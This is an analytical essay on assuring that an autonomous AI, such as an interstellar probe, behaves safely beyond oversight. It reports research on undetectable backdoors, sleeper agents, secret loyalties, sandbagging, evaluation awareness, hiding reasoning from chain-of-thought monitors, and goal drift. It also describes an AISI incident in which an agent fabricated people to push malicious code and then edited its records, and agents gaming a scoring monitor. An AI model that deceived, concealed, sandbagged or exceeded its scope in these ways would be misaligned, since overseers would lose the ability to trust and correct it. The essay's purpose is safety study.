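All these figures assume that the system will meet the same kinds of situation in use as it did in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that estimates the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and stops testing once an upper bound on that probability falls below a chosen threshold. In the simplest case, the inputs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bound must also be calculated from the results as they arrive. Without assumptions about the distribution, the only bound testers could safely set in advance is 100%, because the failures might be spread over a vast number of rare inputs.

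It is hard to test a system that nobody has released before on independent cases that represent the situations it will meet in use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify an AI agent from tests without failures, lists three reasons the results may not carry over. The test situations may differ from those in use, several attempts may share a hidden cause, or the agent may improve between attempts. All three seem likely for a probe with human-level intelligence, which would learn on its journey and arrive somewhere its builders had never seen. If the system can also recognise a test, even a perfect copy of the expected situations measures only how it behaves when it believes someone is watching.

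Published test results often contain too little information to apply the rule of three. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers reported results of zero or nearly zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was based on a count of tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither gives the number of independent trials. If a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, readers cannot calculate a bound. Even 30 independent trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

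### Tampering that inspection misses

A builder who wants to hide a flaw can choose one that no reasonable test will trigger. Reading the program's source code may not reveal it either, as Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a trick that involves a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson's explanation has three stages. First, a program can print an exact copy of its own code, along with any amount of extra material. Second, a compiler can pass on information that no longer appears in its source code. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so an existing compiler has to translate the new one. Thompson gave the example of a symbol for a special character. A programmer writes the character's numerical code into the compiler once and translates it. She can then replace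 the number with the symbol, because the translated compiler already converts the symbol to that number.

In the last stage, Thompson altered a compiler to add a password of his own whenever it translated the Unix program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon notice this, so he added a second alteration, which recognises the compiler itself and puts both alterations back into every new version. Once he had translated the altered compiler, he could delete both alterations from its source code. The source code of both programs would then look innocent, but every new copy of the password program would still contain his password.

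Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code, and suggested that trusting whoever wrote it may matter more. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because some tampering can be detected. The best-known defence uses a second compiler of unrelated origin to rebuild the first from its source code, then compares the result with the original. The two should match exactly, and they will not if only one compiler has been tampered with. But the method needs source code that completely determines the finished program. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that training produces, and nobody can read those numbers as they would read a compiler's source.

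Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest builder can exploit this. Their theorems concern supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples, such as a classifier that approves or refuses loans. They distinguished a black-box inspector, who can submit inputs and see the model's answers, from a white-box inspector, who also has the complete model and its training data.

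A builder can give any model a backdoor that a black-box inspector cannot detect. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives its normal answers unless the input carries a valid signature, and finding such an input without the key is as hard as forging a signature. A white-box inspector might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second theorem covers white-box inspectors, but only for certain training methods that begin by choosing features of the data at random. The builder can follow the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, and no feasible inspection can then distinguish the finished model from one trained honestly.

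Both theorems rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, so someone with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors. Under these assumptions, the theorems rule out a general method that certifies any classifier as free of backdoors by examining the finished product. They do not show that every hidden backdoor is undetectable, and the white-box theorem does not cover the large language models in use today. The rule of three still holds for ordinary inputs, but it gives no protection against the person with the key, who can cause a failure at will. Since the white-box attack works through the random numbers, outsiders would have to check how the builder trained the model as well as the finished model.

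*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. Someone who distrusts the model's answer to *x* can choose *r* at random, ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. If the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, each input, taken alone, is equally likely to be any value, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, whatever *x* is. Repeating this with new values of *r* and taking the most common answer reduces the error further.

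This defence does not require access to the model's code, and it works even against undetectable backdoors. But it requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, which depends on the subject, not the model. Linear and polynomial rules have such a structure, but nobody has found one for what a probe should do when it reaches an inhabited planet.

### Proofs about a model of the world

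Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input at once, including a secret trigger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods that would give AI systems such guarantees. Each method has three components. A world model mathematically describes the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then establishes, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

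For a mining probe, the world model might describe the probe's sensors, its factory and the kinds of object it could encounter. The specification might limit the probability of mining an inhabited body to one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the probe's decisions stay within this limit in every situation the model allows.

Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the builders choose the system and can supply the proof with it. Checking a finished proof is a routine calculation, even when finding it was very hard. The work on undetectable backdoors suggests that builders must plan for the proof from the start. A fast method that could find such proofs for models without backdoors, using only their weights, would expose models with backdoors by failing to find a proof for them, since a false claim has no valid proof. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no such method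 can exist for the models covered by the white-box theorem.

A proof would also reduce the need to trust the builders, since outsiders could check it with their own software. But it would expose a secret loyalty only if that loyalty could lead to something the specification forbids. For example, a probe could obey every rule about inhabited planets and still claim each empty one for its builders. Thompson's trick also remains possible, because a proof about source code does not cover the program that a corrupted compiler produces from it.

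Formal verification has succeeded with some ordinary software. CSER gives the example of an operating system that engineers have guaranteed is implemented correctly. For AI, researchers have produced several of the pieces that verification would need. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites world models that an AI can learn from experience with a measurable error, methods that improve an agent's behaviour while guaranteeing its safety, and ways to turn what a network has learned into symbols that a verifier can reason about. It presents combining these pieces into one reliable agent as a vision for future research.

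Critics object that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the real world. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm to ε if the world model is correct, and there is a probability *m* that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total probability of harm is then at most about ε + *m*. With ε at one in a billion and *m* at 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a better proof would barely lower it. To reduce *m*, builders have to compare the model with reality, which is subject to all the limits of testing. Good predictions don't guarantee safe decisions either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, finds that errors can enter through a system's observations, memory, picture of how things change or evaluation of plans. These errors can then lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

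Supporters of the approach can reply that a world model does not have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that, where feasible, the model include more possibilities than will occur, as a precaution. For example, a proof that a bridge can withstand any wind up to 200 kilometres per hour does not depend on a weather forecast. Outsiders can also read an explicit world model and dispute it, which is harder with assumptions encoded in a network's weights. And a system could compare what it observes with its model and switch to a safe default when the two disagree, provided a safe default exists and the system notices the disagreement in time.

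Builders can be more cautious by adding possibilities to the model, but each one leaves fewer actions that they can prove safe. For a factory on the Moon, they could measure the ground beforehand and keep the list of possibilities short. For a planet that nobody has seen, they might have to allow for so many possibilities that the only action they could prove safe would be to leave the planet alone.

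## Laboratory experiments on hidden and unobserved behaviour

If builders cannot prove that a system will be safe on a planet nobody has seen, they have to infer how it will behave there from how it behaved while they were watching. Researchers can test this inference on a small scale. Some hide a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors find it. Others compare a model's behaviour when it seems to recognise a test with its behaviour at other times, or let it work for a long time and check whether it still pursues its original goal. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models and agents built from them.

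### Searching for planted aims

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors, then put them through standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. It even survived adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which testers who did not know the trigger would have taken for an improvement.

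The experiment shows that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place. It does not show how often models acquire such behaviour, because the researchers planted it themselves. They also knew what they had hidden, whereas a builder considering a release has to search without knowing whether there is anything to find.

Samuel Marks and colleagues organised a blind search of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had trained their model to conceal its aim, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four auditing teams found the aim.

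This is encouraging, but it concerns a single model, and human auditors cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent audit 56 models. They trained one of 14 behaviours into each model by one of two methods, then used one of two kinds of further training to discourage it from confessing. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, a form of secret loyalty. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and listed ten behaviours it might have. An audit succeeded if one of the ten was right.

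With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some targets, but did worse than the best tools that use only its inputs and outputs. The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on the ordinary chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points.

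One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. So auditors can sometimes discover whom a model favours without guessing the name first. In other cases, the agent had the evidence and misread it. Another model became increasingly excited as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the model was flattering users.

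These rates show how much confidence a clean audit can add. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and an audit finds such aims with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.1(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.1*d*).

With *d* at 58%, the result is about 4.5%, and with *d* at 22.2% it is about 8%. Both figures favour the auditor, because the AuditBench agent knew that every model contained a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that secret loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances evade black-box audits.

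Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without one. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One group prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the input contained a password. A second group had to work out which models were sandbagging.

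After a combined 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

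In the second phase, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, so builders may be able to remove this kind of concealment even when they cannot detect it. Taylor and colleagues warned that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than others. Training on answers to other kinds of task also did not work, so builders need a correct answer from the same kind of task. Builders who can write correct answers for a chemistry exam may not know the right answers to the problems a probe would face in another solar system.

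### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know what an auditor should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that the truth about a naturally misaligned model is often unknown, and that it is difficult to control for other explanations for its behaviour. Models with planted flaws are called model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people, and results from them may not carry over to naturally misaligned models.

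Natural flaws could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours with short, narrow training, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings. An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training might leave less distinct traces. However, Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to plan it in their written reasoning, and auditors could not catch them by reading it. A model that developed the habit for its own purposes might be easier to catch because it might have to plan in writing, although it might also adapt when auditors tried to restore its abilities.

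Models do not always reliably show the flaws planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models had the behaviours that auditors were supposed to find. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Seven passed, and the new auditing method worked on all seven. An auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been partly right. AuditBench's main results come from altered versions of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the original. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that what researchers learn by inspecting such models depends strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained.

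Experiments that plant flaws in a model resemble deception by its builders more closely than accidents, because a secret loyalty would also be planted. They may still make the auditor's task look too easy. A company could spend more than researchers do on hiding a loyalty, and it could decide what outsiders may inspect. For some kinds of model, it could also use a backdoor that no feasible inspection would reveal.

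### Behaviour in tests and elsewhere

An audit is also less informative if the model recognises it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asking which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest.

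The measurement has some problems. About 11% of the variation in the ratings came from which model had produced the record, and all the models rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 as especially realistic. The experiment also asked each model a direct question, so it measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they consider if they are being tested while working.

Some models mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, which describes such mentions rising from 20% to 80% during training. Counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing this down.

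Experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when OpenAI and Apollo added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which others changed safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

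*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of its attempts at hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the rest. The two other open-weight models were also unsafe less often when they seemed to suspect a test. This correlation does not show that suspicion made the models safer, because a crude and obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Recognising a test did not always prevent unsafe behaviour. One model wrote that the scenario was simulated and that refusing might be correct, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured the liquid.

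Suppose, however, that the whole difference came from recognising the test. If a model recognised a proportion *a* of its tests, the unsafe rate that testers measured would be

24%·*a* + 39%·(1 − *a*),

while the rate outside tests would be 39%. In *SayDo*, the models' reasoning suggested suspicion in 6% of the hazardous tasks in which they controlled a robot step by step. With *a* at 6%, testers would measure 38%, which is hardly misleading. With *a* at 80%, they would measure 27%.

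A model with a hidden aim could behave well whenever it was in doubt and act on the aim only when it was certain that its release was real, so it would not need to recognise tests reliably. Release beyond oversight would give it unusually good evidence that the release was real. For example, a probe that had travelled for centuries, measured the stars' changing positions and waited longer and longer for replies from Earth could be almost sure that it was not in a laboratory. Builders could simulate some of this, but they would have to fake the readings of every sensor and clock on board.

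### Reading a model's reasoning

Builders can also find evidence in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If a model plans in writing to deceive a tester, a monitor that reads the text can catch the plan even when the final answer looks good. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this method had become less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast.

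When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could hide that it was underperforming on tests, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it asked the model to evade monitoring. But according to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. A model can leave incriminating details out of its reasoning without being told to.

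In the same reports, OpenAI found that Astra kept to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count is hard to interpret. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, the second will receive half as many flags even if both misbehave equally often. A monitor that sees actions as well as reasoning is less vulnerable to this problem, and OpenAI says its monitoring covers both. Still, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model's reasoning is harder to read. The critical commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats some of the apparent improvements as possible warning signs.

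Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The model's remaining failures, its awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring are also relevant to judging its reliability.

The outlook for this kind of evidence also depends on how companies design their models. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in words. Forkast links this design to Astra's less readable reasoning. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more cautious about the cause. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not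 read a model's reasoning at all. Nobody could monitor a probe in time to stop it even if its reasoning were readable, but if it were unreadable, its builders would lose one of the few ways to learn, before launch, why it behaved well.

### Long runs and drifting goals

A system can also pass its tests honestly and change later. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned goal, in a simulated investment fund. An AI agent was given a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news stories and emails that pushed it towards profit instead but never ordered it to change its goal. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its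 goal when left alone, but 60% under pressure, would score 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the assigned goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was lower emissions and the pressure favoured profit, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Stating the goal more firmly reduced drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

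Newer models did much better on the same kind of test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift in any of them under pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted. But when each model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, along with the record of its decisions, several newer models continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the correct goal in their messages but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

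Error correction can deliver the original instructions intact to every new self-replicating probe. But if a probe also passes on its logs so that its offspring can learn from its experience, the offspring may continue any drift the logs contain. Builders could withhold the logs, but each generation would then start without its parent's experience.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the assigned goal after 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old one. Resistance to pressure and willingness to accept a correction are therefore separate properties, and builders have to test for both. These simulations ran for only a few dozen steps, and nobody has shown how drift grows over a period close to the length of an interstellar flight.

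### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI, the British institute, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people, whereas those in the fund simulations could harm only imaginary investors. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

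AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Its figures imply the following division by run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm to anyone. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but it did so to carry out its task.

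The conditions partly explain this. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. But in other runs, agents did the same even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation might behave worse in tests than after release, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

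The figure of 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of one connected series. The other models' 44 runs without incident are also weak evidence. Even if those runs were independent, the rule of three allows a rate of up to about 7%.

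The incident still comes closer than the other experiments to behaviour without observation. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and the institute noticed only when its general security system detected unusual traffic leaving its network. It then stopped every run within an hour. Before that, the main safeguard against harm was the caution of outsiders who could reject what the agent offered them, and a released system might not meet anyone able to refuse.

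### Repairing known failures

The most hopeful results concern training bad behaviour out of models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can find ways to do this. It covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and saw their scores on three to five public tests, but never the questions.

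The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also improved results on a test the agents did not know about, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This makes it less likely that the agents had merely taught the models to pass particular tests. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after about six hours on average. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

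In a separate trial, an agent based on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. Such a method could raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

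A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it had tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the results that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

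If repairs like these hold up, builders could lower the probability that a system has a known kind of flaw, as they must before releasing it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. Their method also needs a test that reveals the failure, and they expect some failures to be too new or rare to have one, or to appear only during days of work. As a partial remedy, they propose turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the model would struggle to recognise as a test. But someone must observe the failure first, and if it appears only after release, that may be too late.

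## Machines and models already beyond recall

In May 1999 an AI program called Remote Agent took control of the NASA spacecraft Deep Space 1. Within a day it stopped issuing commands because of a fault that had never appeared in thousands of runs on Earth. Its engineers could investigate by radio, halt the program and try again. Operators of a missile defence system have no such chance during a battle, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies. All three cases provide evidence about releasing systems beyond oversight, though none involves a general agent acting alone.

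### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft controllers normally send a detailed list of commands with a time for each. Remote Agent's controllers sent goals instead, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and the software decided how to achieve them. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how its parts divided the work. A planner turned the goals into a schedule and rejected low-priority goals that did not fit. An executive carried out the schedule. A diagnostic program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of it, identified what had failed and recommended a repair. If the executive could not rescue a plan, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

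Either ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software could disable Remote Agent with a single command. Engineers also checked beforehand that its planned commands broke no flight rules.

The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic simulators, so it did most of its testing on faster, cruder ones. Nayak and colleagues report that the team fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. As the flight approached, the team became less willing to fix bugs, because each repair changed a system it had already tested. From January 1999, a board reviewed every proposed change. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, and the team often chose to avoid the conditions that would trigger a known bug. Builders who cannot send a repair after launch would find it harder to choose between a known flaw and a barely tested fix.

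Another group at NASA had examined part of the executive in 1997 by model checking, a kind of formal verification in which a computer explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the group needed about 12 person-weeks to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The checker then explored up to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. It found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

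One error involved a monitoring task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. Before sleeping, the task checked a counter for changes it had missed. If a change occurred between the check and the sleep, the task missed the signal and stayed asleep when it should have handled a problem. The group recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. Its planner soon surprised the team by searching for a plan differently than it had on the ground, though the plan it produced was correct. Engineers later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one in the simulator. The software then handled a simulated fault, a camera that seemed to be stuck on, by making a new plan that left the camera running.

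At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine. One of the executive's tasks had checked for new events, found none, and gone to sleep just after an event arrived. A second task was waiting for a signal from the first, so neither could continue, which programmers call a deadlock. The mistake had the same form as the one from 1997, but it was in a different part of the program, written after the model-checking group finished its work.

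In *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the scientists says the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. If those runs had been independent and representative of the flight, the rule of three would have put the bug's frequency below one run in 1,000. It then appeared on the first flight. The team may have been very unlucky, but more likely the ground tests were not representative. According to Havelund and colleagues, the deadlock depended on the exact timing of the two tasks, which is highly sensitive to the environment in which the software runs.

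The executive could still accept low-level commands, and the team used them to find out what had happened. Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* reports that a ground command halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., nine hours after the team noticed the problem. Engineers found the cause that afternoon and wrote a repair, but mission managers refused to send it without more testing. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur and let the unrepaired software operate again on Friday, in a six-hour run that the team had designed and tested overnight. That run met the remaining objectives, although a fault in other software interrupted the start of the ion engine.

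Deep Space 1 was about 96 million kilometres away, so a command and its reply took nearly 11 minutes. The ground team took much longer than that, but they had time because the spacecraft was in no danger with its engine running. Without a radio link, the software executive would have waited indefinitely unless the on-board fault protection had intervened.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested whether model checking could have caught it. They received the code without being told where the error was. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others built a model of those lines without knowing what their colleagues suspected. Within a weekend, the checker found the deadlock, which thousands of runs had missed. The test was not completely blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members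 recognised the mistake from 1997. The method's weakness was coverage, since in 1997 it could not check code that nobody had yet written.

### Autonomy on Mars

Mars rovers have gradually become more independent. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. The previous record was the 2.4 kilometres that Opportunity's software evaluated in 14 years. Only about 6.2% of Curiosity's driving was autonomous, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Curiosity had to stop to work out its path, whereas Perseverance can usually do so while moving.

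AutoNav makes narrow decisions. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* explains that people choose the general route through a boulder field and the rover steers around the rocks. On Curiosity, another program checks the rover's condition eight times a second during a drive and stops the rover if, for example, it tilts too far. The rover can then wait for instructions. Stopping would be less useful to a machine that nobody could instruct, because it would have to decide for itself when to start again.

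NASA also waits to grant independence until it has less to lose. It first installed AEGIS, a program that chooses rocks to study, on Opportunity after the rover had spent almost six years on Mars and finished its main mission. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators let AEGIS perform more and more of the steps in planning an observation before they let it carry one out. NASA included AEGIS in the main mission of a third rover, Perseverance, only after the program had worked on Opportunity and Curiosity.

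In December 2025 a language model planned a rover's route for the first time. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude examined images and height data from orbit and chose waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. Before sending the resulting commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

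People reviewed the route that JPL describes as made "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that the model had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers adjusted the route. Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, though the company has an interest in that result. The model planned the route on Earth, where people could correct it before the rover moved, so the drives show that the model can plan a route under supervision but not how it would behave without any.

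Some mistakes cannot be repaired even with a working radio link. According to Anthropic's account, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

The spacecraft record suggests that engineers can build machines that do well-defined jobs for hours or days without help and stop when something looks wrong. But most of these successes depended on people who could study a failure and send new instructions. They are weak evidence about an agent with broad goals and no link to its operators, because that agent would meet situations nobody had planned for, and its first serious error might be permanent.

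### What an interstellar machine would have to do

Hobbs and colleagues, from NASA, the US military and other organisations, proposed a way to judge when autonomous space software is ready for use. They argued that NASA's usual nine-step scale of technical maturity leaves out trust, because it assumes human controllers supply the values and context. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels therefore have two nine-step scales.

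The readiness scale runs from an idea to software that has succeeded in several missions. Its steps cover how well tests support the software, how realistic the conditions it has run in are, how complete the code is, and how well people can work with it. The trust scale is based on who must find the system acceptable and understandable: its designer at levels 1 and 2, a tester at levels 3 and 4, an operator at levels 5 to 8, and finally the whole community of operators. High trust in software with low readiness indicates overconfidence.

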